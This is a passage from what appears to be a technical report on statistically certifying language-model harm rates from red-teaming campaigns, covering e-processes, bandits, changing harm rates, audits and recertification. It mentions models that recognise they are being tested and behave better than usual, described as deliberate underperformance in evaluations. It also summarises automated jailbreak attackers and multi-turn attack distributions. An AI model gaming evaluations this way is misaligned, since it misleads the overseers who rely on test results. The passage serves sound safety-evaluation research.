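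False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither a keyword check nor a Qwen3 judge counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the keyword check counted a success on every request and the Qwen3 judge on half of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic. FAR.AI's judge has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 90% of the time.

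Asking the same judge again would not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on its main benchmark.

### When a whole campaign is one trial

Human experts and many attack programs write each prompt after reading the model's last response. Kaur counts the whole series of prompts as a single trial, even if there are a hundred. A second trial has to use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

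When a bandit chooses which category to sample next, each attempt is still a random draw from that category. In a campaign, the tester writes each new prompt in response to the model's last answer, so the prompt is not a random draw from any fixed set. Only the campaign as a whole can be repeated, so its results can support a claim only about how often campaigns succeed.

The same reasoning applies to conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) draw whole conversations at random by moving between related questions, and calculate confidence intervals for the probability of a catastrophic response. For the worst model, the lower limit was as high as 70%. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) also estimates uncertainty by resampling both the test questions and entire runs of an automated attack. Resampling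 the questions matters because a fresh run on the same requests is not fully independent evidence, as the correlation of 0.62 between Alotaibi and Ahmed's runs shows.

A few failed campaigns can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unacceptable model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. Each failure then favours the acceptable model by a factor of 9, and three independent failures by a factor of 729. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, each failure would favour it by a factor of only 1.5. The tester has to measure the higher rate on a model known to be vulnerable and needs some estimate of the lower one.

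Certifying that campaigns succeed less than 1% of the time requires far more campaigns. Ten categories would each need 299 failed campaigns, so a budget of 20,000 attempts would allow fewer than seven prompts per campaign.

### Bandits with dependent samples

Most bandit theory for correlated results assumes mixing, meaning that the correlation fades over time. *Stationary Mixing Bandits* (2014) groups an arm's results into blocks so that the dependence between them becomes weak. *Restless dependent bandits with fading memory* (Zadorozhnyi, Blanchard and Carpentier, 2019) shows that if the correlation fades quickly, the loss from pulling inferior arms has the same upper bound as with independent results, up to a constant factor. If it fades slowly, the bound gains an extra term that does not depend on the number of arms. Both papers aim to maximize reward rather than limit the chance of a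 wrong verdict.

Research on Markov chains, in which each result depends on the arm's current state, comes closer to certification. *Optimal Best Markovian Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2019) shows that Track-and-Stop, a standard algorithm for independent results, can find the best Markovian arm with at most about four times the minimum number of pulls when the error limit is very small. *Best Arm Identification in Restless Markov Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karthik, Reddy and Tan, 2022) allows arms to keep changing while nobody samples them, but assumes the learner knows how each kind of arm changes and only has to match the kinds to the arms. None of these papers addresses thresholding.

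The tests can fail even when the correlation between attempts fades quickly. Suppose a harmful output follows a harmless one 0.5% of the time and another harmful one 50.5% of the time. The long-run harm rate is 1%, and the correlation almost disappears within ten attempts. Yet 299 consecutive attempts all produce harmless outputs 22% of the time. The e-process also loses its guarantee, because the conditional harm rate is only 0.5% after every harmless output. Template families are worse, since attempts from one family stay correlated however many the tester makes, and the mixing theorems do not apply.

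If the tester draws a new family at random for each attempt, the results are independent and the bounds for APT and APGAI apply unchanged. If the tester takes several attempts from each family, APT's upper bound still holds with each family treated as one pull, because it requires only independent scores between 0 and 1. But T then counts families, not attempts. With 25 attempts per family, the budget of 20,000 covers 800 families, so the e-process can clear at most two categories at 373 families each. Clearing all ten would take at least 3,730 families, which limits the tester to five attempts per family.

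## Harm rates that change during testing

If a developer replaces a content filter halfway through a test, the earlier results come from a system that the developer won't release. Harm rates can also change because the testers improve or because the service around the model changes. The tester must then decide whether the certificate covers the harm rate at the start, the average rate or the rate at the end, since these can differ.

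### Three causes of change

The first cause is patching, where the developer retrains the model or adjusts its filters after testers report successful attacks. The certificate should then cover the version to be released, and attempts on earlier versions don't count towards it. A patch may fix only the reported prompts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and on a fresh set. Only the fresh attempts should count towards certification, because the old cases aren't ordinary draws from a category.

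The measured harm rate can also rise during testing because testers learn. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes an automated attacker that analyzes its failures and then succeeds on many requests it had previously failed, although it also gets more attempts per request in the later stage. Real attackers can learn too, so the relevant rate is the one at the end of the campaign, when the testers are most skilled.

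The third cause is changes to the service itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers use. Even how a server batches requests can change a model's outputs, as *agent-risk* notes. If such fluctuations will continue after release, the average over the campaign is a reasonable target for ordinary use. It is less suitable against attackers, who can wait until the harm rate is high. For example, a category with a harm rate of 10% for a twentieth of the time and zero otherwise averages only 0.5%.

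*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly distinguishes the "running" risk, averaged over time, from the "instantaneous" risk.

### Clearing a category too early

Suppose a category has a harm rate of zero for the first 400 attempts and 5% afterwards. The e-process with an alternative of 0.2% clears the category at attempt 373, and a tester who then moves on to other categories never sees the change.

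The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that the conditional harm rate was at least 1% at every attempt. But the developer needs to know that the rate is below 1% now, or on average, and the rejection doesn't establish either.

The table compares three histories of 2,000 attempts in one category.

| Harm rate | Average | Rate at the end | Attempt at which the category clears |
|---|---|---|---|
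| 0% for 400 attempts, then 5% | 4% | 5% | 373 |
| 0% for 1,900 attempts, then 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 373 |
| 5% for 400 attempts, then 0% after a patch | 1% | 0% | Not within 2,000 |

In the last row, the results from before the patch delay certification of a model that the developer has since fixed. The first 400 attempts produce about 20 harmful outputs, and the tester would need nearly 4,000 clean attempts after the patch to offset them. With a new e-process for the patched version, the tester would need only 373.

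The tester can start again after a patch because the patched model is a different system, whereas restarting on an unchanged model would break the error limit. Even so, if a developer tests ten versions that all fall short of the standard, with a 5% error limit for each, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. The tester can prevent this by allowing 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on, which adds up to at most 5%. The first version then needs 459 clean attempts to pass and the second needs 545, with each later version needing 86 more than the one before.

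### Testing the average so far

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct confidence sequences for an average that may itself be moving. Their target after t attempts is

(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_t) / t,

where hᵢ is the conditional harm rate at attempt i. The attempts need not be independent or share a harm rate.

This generality requires many attempts when harm rates are low. With Howard and colleagues' ready-made formula for a two-sided 95% confidence sequence, the upper limit falls below 1% only after 1,491 attempts with no harmful output. If a category steadily produces harm 0.2% of the time, getting the limit below 1% would take about 3,200 attempts. Howard and colleagues mention another version that may be tighter. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) covers the same moving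 average with a normal approximation, but that approximation is risky when a category has produced only a handful of harmful outputs.

The e-process can do the same job more cheaply if the bet never changes. With a fixed alternative q, the expected multiplier for an attempt with conditional harm rate h is

1 + (τ − h)(τ − q) / (τ(1 − τ)).

This multiplier is linear in h and equals 1 when h = τ. For a given average harm rate, the product of the multipliers is largest when all the rates are equal. If the average is at least τ, the product is therefore at most 1, even if some of the rates are far below τ. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 5% chance that the evidence is ever 20 or more while the average conditional rate so far is at least 1%.

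A clean category still needs only 373 attempts, but the tester has to use the final value of the evidence, not its highest earlier value. In the first history, the evidence is about 25 when the harm rate jumps, and it falls below 1 after about 45 more attempts. By attempt 2,000 it is nearly zero, so the category doesn't pass.

Changing the bet during testing breaks this guarantee. Suppose a tester bets nothing during 400 attempts at a 5% harm rate, then bets 80% of the money during 373 attempts at a 0% harm rate. The evidence reaches 20 even though the average harm rate is 2.6%. The guarantee for Cho and colleagues' betting rule, which learns from earlier results, holds only when each arm's conditional mean stays constant. Dividing the money between several fixed bets at the start is still valid.

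A correct statement about the average harm rate can mislead when the rate has changed. In the second history, if the expected five harmful outputs occurred, the evidence at attempt 2,000 would be about 3,000. The category's average harm rate is indeed below 1%, but the model now produces harm 5% of the time.

### Detecting a rise

Change detection looks for a rise that an average would hide. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build it from e-processes. Here the e-process measures evidence that the harm rate has risen above 1%, so harmful outputs increase it. Because nobody knows when a change might happen, the tester starts a new e-process at every attempt and adds them all together. The total M follows a simple rule:

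new M = L × (old M + 1),

where L is the multiplier for the latest result and the 1 is the e-process that has just started. An alternative, called CUSUM, follows only the most promising starting point and replaces old M + 1 with the larger of old M and 1.

If the conditional harm rate stays at or below 1%, M grows by at most 1 per attempt on average. A false alarm at M = 20,000 therefore takes at least 20,000 attempts on average. The attempts need not be independent. The argument also covers ten categories at once, because the sum of their totals also grows by at most 1 per attempt on average, however the tester divides the attempts. In Shin and colleagues' example, their method detected in the 2014–15 season that a basketball team's scoring had improved.

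With an alternative harm rate of 5%, each harmful output multiplies the total by 5, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.96. If a category's harm rate jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about 240 further attempts in that category to go off. A tester who stops attacking a category once it clears will never make those attempts, so cleared categories need some further sampling.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the detector can still miss a change. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, harmless outputs shrink this total faster than harmful ones increase it, and the alarm may not go off for a very long time. Shin and colleagues combine detectors with different alternatives to catch changes of different sizes, but a rise to just over 1% will always be slow to detect. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't certify the model's harm rate, though an alarm is a good reason to start a new test.

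### When results can follow any pattern

The harm rate can also change with the time of day, other customers' traffic or something unknown to the tester. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which an adversary chooses the result of every arm in every round before the first round. The learner chooses one arm per round, sees only that result, and at the end must name the arm with the highest total. The paper first appeared in 2018, and the authors have since proved its main results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

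A learner that always samples the arm with the best record, or drops arms early, is easy to fool. The adversary can give a good arm poor results at the start and reveal its quality after the learner has left. The defence is to choose at random, so that every arm keeps some chance of being sampled. With K arms and a smallest gap of Δ between the best arm's average and another's, choosing every arm with equal probability has an error of at most

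K × exp(−3T / (28H)), where H = K/Δ².

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor in the exponent. Their lower bound requires at least 4,096 arms, which they think is probably an artefact of the proof. They split the rounds into two halves. In the first half, at least one of the K − 1 arms behind the leader gets on average no more than 1/(K − 1) of the samples, however the learner divides them. In the second half, the adversary gives this arm enough reward to bring its total close to the leader's. A small difference in the arm's first-half rewards then determines whether it finishes just ahead of the leader or just behind, and the learner has seen too few of those rewards to tell reliably which will happen.

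Degenne's theorem also favours even sampling in the worst case, but for harm rates that stay fixed. Adaptive sampling can still do much better on many fixed-rate problems. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, in general, no learner is optimal for both fixed and changing rates. A learner that is efficient on fixed-rate problems quickly concentrates on the leading arms, and on some problems it then samples the others too little to detect a later change. If its error on those problems shrinks faster than a certain rate, there is a table of results on which it errs with probability at least 1/16.

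How much harder the problem becomes when the learner must also withstand an adversary depends on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. If the gaps are all equal, uniform sampling is optimal for both stable and adversarial rewards. In an example with 100 arms, the difficulty measure is 3,200 for a learner that can rely on stable rewards, about 22,600 for one that must also withstand an adversary, and 160,000 for uniform sampling. A compromise algorithm samples each arm with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With ten arms, the top-ranked arm gets 34% of the samples and the last arm gets 3.4%. The algorithm's error matches the best possible compromise up to logarithmic factors.

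Maynard-Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, that algorithms designed for stable rewards can fail completely when an arm's value changes. They show that the worst case is less severe when arms share known features, because a learner then has to compare only arms that could compete directly to be the best.

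### A threshold test for changing rates

These theorems are about ranking categories, but a release decision doesn't depend on which category is worst. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to thresholds but do not work out the extension, which requires the weighting they use in their proofs.

Suppose the tester chooses each category at random, with known probabilities. For a given category, let hₜ be its harm rate at attempt t of the campaign and pₜ the probability of choosing it then. The tester records 1/pₜ if they attack that category and the output is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is

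pₜ × hₜ × (1/pₜ) = hₜ.

The average score over all T attempts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the category's average harm rate over the whole campaign, including the times when the tester was attacking another category. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. It requires pₜ to be above zero at every attempt. APT and APGAI do not choose at random, so the method cannot be used with them as they stand.

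To limit false release, the tester needs to know how often this estimate comes out too low. The scores are never negative, and the expected square of each one is hₜ/pₜ. If the changes don't depend on the tester's choices and pₜ never falls below p, a Bernstein-type inequality shows that a category whose campaign average is at least τ gets an estimate of c or less with probability at most

exp(−T × p × (τ − c)² / (2τ)).

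With ten categories, equal probabilities and 20,000 attempts, this is 5% when c is 0.45%. That allows nine harmful outputs in the roughly 2,000 attempts each category receives.

Equal probabilities also permit an exact calculation. If a category's harm rate averages 1% over the campaign, an attack would produce a harmful output at about 200 of the 20,000 moments. The tester catches each of these with probability one in ten. The chance of catching 12 or fewer is about 3% if there are exactly 200, or 4% if the harm rates average 1% and the results are otherwise independent. The tester can therefore allow 12 harmful outputs, whatever the order of safe and unsafe periods. The Clopper-Pearson test allows the same number in 2,000 attempts at a constant rate.

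Random timing therefore performs almost as well as a fixed even split. Its main drawback is that the tester gives up the uneven split that the 0.8% category needs, and that category still passes only about 19% of the time. If the tester chooses uniformly for half the attempts and adaptively for the rest, the guaranteed probability for a neglected category falls to 5%, and c falls to 0.23%. A category with a steady harm rate of 0.2% that received none of the adaptive attempts would then pass only about two-thirds of the time.

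Howard and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate the effect of a treatment when the probability of receiving it depends on earlier outcomes. Their limits are valid at any stopping time, but they too require a minimum probability for each option. They also assume that the possible outcomes are fixed in advance, which is not true if a developer patches whichever category has just failed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues think that, under extra conditions, their bounds might extend to an adversary who reacts to the learner, but starting a new test is simpler for a patched model.

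A certificate for the campaign average does not predict the result of the next attempt because, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out, an adversary can choose that result without regard to the earlier ones. The certificate applies to later use only if the same mix of conditions continues.

### Testers who improve with practice

When harm rates change because testers are learning, they follow a more regular pattern than arbitrary change. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study arms whose expected reward rises or stays the same with each pull, and the increases never get larger. The best arm is the one that would have the highest expected reward after receiving the whole budget of pulls.

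Early results understate this final value, so Mussi and colleagues use only the most recent ones, such as the last quarter of those from each arm. The final value can be estimated cautiously by assuming that improvement stops now, or optimistically by extending the recent improvement in a straight line to the end of the budget. Because each increase is no larger than the one before, the true final value should lie between these two estimates, apart from random error.

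A safety certificate would need the optimistic estimate, which is very noisy for rare harms. Suppose a category has had 2,000 attempts, with two harmful outputs in the last 500 and one in the 500 before that. The cautious estimate is 0.4%. Extending the increase to 20,000 attempts gives an optimistic estimate of nearly 8%, almost all of which comes from one extra harmful output.

Mussi and colleagues also prove that for some problems with many arms, no algorithm can reliably find the best arm below a minimum budget, even if the results contain no randomness, because an arm that starts slowly may still overtake the leader. In their simulation with five arms, the best arm changed at a budget of 185 pulls, and every algorithm tested chose the wrong arm more than 20% of the time with smaller budgets.

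Assuming that improvements shrink over time would rule out a category whose harm rate stays at zero for 400 attempts and then jumps to 5%. Some evidence from red-teaming supports this assumption. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks which rewrite a prompt step by step had most of their successes early. One such method had 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step, and far fewer by the third. But this evidence only covers refinement within a single attack. A tester who discovers a new technique after weeks of failure can improve suddenly, and a certificate that assumed otherwise would then be wrong.

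Separating practice from measurement is safer. The testers first improve their attacks for as long as the budget allows. They then fix the procedure and make the certification attempts without further learning. For an automated attacker, this means saving its state and starting every attempt from that state. The certificate then covers attackers at that level of skill, not those who practise for longer.

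### Recertification after a change

To decide whether a new version of a certified model needs a full new test, a developer first has to establish whether anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model customers receive may not be the one that the compliance documents describe. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token of output and compare the average probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can't show whether the model has become more harmful, and it could miss a new output filter that doesn't affect those probabilities.

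*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model's behaviour has changed. The auditor sends the same prompts to the certified model and the current one and scores both responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. The test reports a change when the winnings reach 20 times the starting stake. The auditor can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences.

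Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models that they had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

The 5% limit covers false alarms, not missed changes, so a test that raises no alarm is not enough to renew a certificate. Comparing two models also takes longer for rare harms than for average toxicity. If the harm rate rose from 0.2% to 2%, even the best betting strategy would need about 350 prompts on average to detect the change, with each prompt sent to both models. A change in behaviour also doesn't always mean that a category fails the standard. A rise from 0.2% to 0.6% keeps it within the standard, while a smaller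 rise from 0.9% to 1.1% puts it over the limit.

*agent-risk*, from October 2026, addresses what old evidence can still prove. It concerns AI agents whose actions pass through a gate, which uses a monitor's risk score to allow or block each one. When the developer proposes a new gate, the method replays every logged episode up to the first point where the new gate would act differently. Three things can happen:

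- The two gates never differ, so the logged result still stands.
- The new gate ends the episode, and the result is whatever harm had already occurred.
- The new gate refuses an action and lets the agent try again, which no log can settle.

Only episodes of the last kind need new runs, which start from saved copies of the agent's environment. The researchers tried this with 7,200 logged episodes and two gates that allow retries. They would approve a gate only if the evidence indicated a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%.

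| | Harm according to the log alone | With targeted new runs | In live tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The old log was not enough to decide either case, but the new runs led to the same decisions as live testing. They took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. This saving depends on the old log, and the researchers worked out the size of the live test only afterwards. The harm rates here are also far above 1%. For a rate near 1%, a margin of error of one percentage point would be useless.

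Tests of past behaviour do not cover a system that behaves differently after release. Replay, for example, assumes that the agent does not react to the change in advance. When the researchers announced the gate in the prompt, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, more than they had predicted from the logs.

The same reasoning can save attempts in red-teaming. Suppose a developer adds a filter that replaces some responses with refusals and changes nothing else. For attacks that consist of a single prompt, the harm rate cannot rise, so every category that has passed remains below the threshold. The tester can also run saved responses through the filter to see which harmful ones it blocks. But if the developer designed the filter around those responses, the tester cannot use them to judge how well it works on others. If attackers can continue the conversation after a refusal, the tester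 needs new attempts, as with a gate that allows retries.

When *agent-risk* reran 99 logged episodes with a new model, the model reproduced none of them, so the old log could not be used as evidence about the new model. A red team testing a new model can use earlier results to choose its attacks, but it has to restart the evidence in every category at 1.

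## Attacks chosen or invented by the testers

Red-teamers decide which category to attack next, write or pick the prompts, and invent kinds of attack that nobody had listed, so their attempts are seldom all random draws from a fixed list. Each of these choices affects a certificate differently.

Choosing among listed categories does no harm if each has its own e-process, so the testers can follow a bandit algorithm or a hunch.

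Choosing prompts within a category changes which harm rate the test measures. The category in the earlier example has a harm rate of 0.8% because one family of attacks makes up a tenth of the prompts and works 8% of the time. A tester who takes half of the prompts from that family measures 4%, while one who avoids the family measures zero and clears the category after 373 attempts. Each result is valid for the prompts the tester chose, but neither gives the harm rate for prompts drawn at random from the category.

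Testers who invent attack categories can add new ones during testing. A new category cannot cause a false release as long as its evidence starts at 1 and has to reach 20, like the rest. Splitting a category is riskier, because a tester who moves the prompts behind two harmful outputs into a new category, and keeps the other results as evidence for the old one, has deleted the evidence against the model. Both parts therefore need fresh attempts. Clearing every category on the list, however long it is, provides no evidence about kinds of attack that are missing from it.

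### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what a tester with this much freedom can conclude. They assume that prompts come from some distribution and look for a "failure mode", a group of prompts that makes up at least a share ε of the distribution and on which the model does worse than a set threshold. In terms of harm, they test two hypotheses at once:

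- **The model's null:** no failure mode exists, so every group of at least size ε has an acceptable harm rate.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m attempts, the auditor's strategy will reach a failure mode, and every group it chooses from then on will be one.

Zhou and colleagues run one e-process against the model's null and another against the auditor's null, and stop when either reaches 20. The model fails if they reject the model's null and passes this particular audit if they reject the auditor's. The two nulls cannot both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error limit.

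They can both be false, however, if a failure mode exists and the auditor never settles on it. Neither verdict then counts as an error. An audit could pass a flawed model every time and still stay within its 5% error limit, so the limit does not cap the rate of false release.

Closing the gap requires an "asymptotically consistent" strategy, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the harm rates of the groups the strategy chooses converge to a value above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such a strategy, as m grows without limit, exactly one of the two nulls is true, so passing the audit means that the model has no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a good enough method of learning where harm occurs can meet the condition, and so can some bandit algorithms. But because the condition only describes what happens as m grows without limit, it doesn't specify how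 large m must be, and no finite run can confirm that a strategy meets it.

A model can fail the audit at any time but cannot reliably pass early. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test with a 5% error limit can pass a model before attempt m at most 5% of the time, however safe the model is. To see why, suppose m is 40 and a test often passes models at attempt 30. A second auditor could make the same choices up to attempt 39 and then find a failure mode at attempt 40. The first 39 results would look the same in both audits, so the test would pass the model at attempt 30 equally often in both, and in the second audit those passes would be errors.

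The e-process for a listed category can clear that category sooner because it tests the category's harm rate, whereas the auditor's null hypothesis concerns what a strategy will find later, which depends partly on choices the auditor has not made yet.

Even after attempt m, a pass shows little by itself, because the procedure tests whether every group the auditor chooses from then on is a failure mode, and one acceptable group makes this false. Suppose an auditor chooses at random among ten categories, nine with a harm rate of 0.2% and one with a rate of 2%. The auditor sees harm in 0.38% of attempts. If the test uses 0.2% as its alternative, the evidence for passing reaches 20 about 1,600 attempts after m on average, and the audit nearly always passes this failing model. A separate e-process for the 2% category would clear that category less than 5% of the time.

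### How weak auditors pass flawed models

Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments. The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers and a threshold of 85% accuracy. Chemistry was the failure mode in three versions of the simulated model. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in one version, 50–75% in another and 60–77% in the third, varying within each range with the level of the question. A fourth version had no failure mode. Accuracy in biology and physics was at least 85% in all four versions. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, m was 40, and the researchers ran 100 audits for each combination of model and method.

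They compared four kinds of auditor:

- A stratified auditor sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels.
- A pre-learned auditor used 30 extra questions to decide in advance where to look.
- An adaptive auditor retrained small neural networks after every answer and went where they predicted low accuracy.
- An oracle knew the failure mode from the start.

The oracle could fail the model after as few as 15 to 25 questions. The adaptive auditor found the failure mode far more often than the stratified and pre-learned auditors, which followed fixed plans. Those two often missed it, and their audits then frequently passed the flawed model. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct but warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

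The adaptive auditor did best with a test that estimated the failure rate as it went and divided its stake among all possible starting points. An auditor needs time to find a failure mode, and dividing the stake keeps the test from losing all of it on early attempts that find nothing. Shin and colleagues' change detectors also start a new e-process at every attempt, but in this test the stakes add up to 1, which preserves the 5% limit.

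When the model had no failure mode, all the methods usually passed it. The better methods needed more questions to reach that result because they kept choosing the groups that looked worst.

The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that had extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled the same notes, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the categories, and 11 of the 28 were below the threshold. In 40 audits of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. The test that had done best on GPQA again failed the system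 most often and with the fewest comparisons, apart from the oracle.

Both thresholds allow failure rates of 15% or more. A 1% standard would need larger samples, because it takes hundreds of attempts to show that even a category with a 2% failure rate does not meet it.

### What a clean campaign is worth

A clean result from a weak red team is poor evidence because the team would probably have got the same result from an unacceptable model. Kaur measures this with two success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unacceptable model, and q₀ the probability that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. A clean campaign then provides

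κ = log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

of evidence that the model is acceptable. Each bit doubles the odds. With rates of 90% and 10%, one clean campaign gives 3.17 bits, the factor of 9 in the earlier illustration. A fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% one would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much.

If both rates are 90%, a clean campaign provides no evidence. Kaur concludes that an attack success rate is the wrong measure of a red team, since it gives at most q₁. The table also gives the share of acceptable models that would have a clean campaign.

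| Success against an unacceptable model (q₁) | Success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Bits per clean campaign | Acceptable models that stay clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6.64 | 1% |

The last row shows a weakness in Kaur's measure, which reflects only how much a clean result would be worth if it occurred. The procedure in that row has the highest score in the table, but 99 in 100 acceptable models would not produce a clean result under it. A developer choosing a red team should therefore look at q₀ as well as κ.

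Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. The measurement takes a lot of work when each trial is a whole campaign. If 29 campaigns against the control all succeed, the 95% lower limit for q₁ is 90%. Showing that q₀ is no more than 10% would take another 29 campaigns, all unsuccessful, against an acceptable model.

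Finding the acceptable model is even harder, because the developer would need some other proof that it is acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough, since it gives a lower limit on κ, but the developer would still need a way to establish that upper limit.

A model without any safety training is a poor positive control, because almost every attack succeeds against it and even a weak red team would appear to have a q₁ near 100%. The models that a 1% standard has to catch are much more resistant. A campaign of 50 independent attempts succeeds 39% of the time against a model with a harm rate of 1% and 22% of the time against one with a rate of 0.5%, so a clean campaign provides only 0.36 bits of evidence. The GPQA experiment suggests that it would be better to plant failure modes of several sizes and count how often each auditor finds them. A developer could do this with fine-tuned copies of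 the model under test.

If the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, q₁ is lower for the real target than for the control, and the formula overstates the evidence. Testers cannot measure this effect with a control. Kaur regards it as the most serious case of models deliberately underperforming in evaluations.

### Test prompts and real attacks

A red team can do well against its controls and still use prompts unlike those the model will receive after release. Kaur points out that a test that finds no harm then puts no upper bound on the harm rate in use. Harmful prompts could make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of the traffic.

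Kaur compared two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, and 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real queries came from ordinary use and a good collection of attacks should differ from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

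Without such a collection, the developer has to assume some link between test prompts and real ones. The simplest assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 20, keeping the rate in use below 1% requires a test rate below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 clean random attempts to establish.

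The same 5,990 attempts would also rule out every failure mode that makes up at least 5% of the tested prompts, because an attacker who uses only one such group makes its prompts at most 20 times as common. Random sampling can therefore establish the model's null directly, without a consistent search. However, the standard is much stricter, and the average harm rate of the model in the running example, 0.26%, is too high to meet it. No value of c covers a kind of attack that never appears in the test.

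Another reply is to define the distribution of attacks exactly and limit the claim to it. Wang and colleagues take this approach with C3LLM, their method for certifying conversations. They started from 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and for each one they collected 100 related but less harmful questions written by language models. They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation:

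- Random questions, with a jailbreak added 20% of the time.
- A path through questions that resemble each other.
- A similar path that ends close to the harmful request.
- A path that tends to move towards the request after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

The path that reacts to refusals is adaptive, but its definition includes the rule for reacting, so each conversation is still an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations of each kind for every request, used GPT-4o as the judge, and calculated 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. The table shows the median cybercrime intervals for three of the six models, all released in 2025.

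| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Linked questions | Ending near the request | Reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

Conversations with jailbreaks were the most dangerous kind for DeepSeek-R1 and the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4, so no single distribution is the worst case for every model. A developer who certified Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreak conversations alone would have seen its most favourable result. The samples are also too small for a 1% standard. Fifty conversations with no harmful response leave an upper limit of 7.1% on the harm rate, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 such conversations for each request and each distribution.

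A certificate can cover a whole set of distributions if the model has to pass on every one. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker can adjust settings such as the number of steps. It calculates a p-value for each setting and bases the verdict on the largest, so the model passes only if the evidence is strong enough at every setting. The same reasoning lets each of ten categories use the full 5% limit. To avoid testing every setting, *PROSAC* uses a bandit algorithm to search for the largest p-value. The guarantee covers only one named attack at a fixed strength, whatever its settings.

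### Attack types that nobody has found

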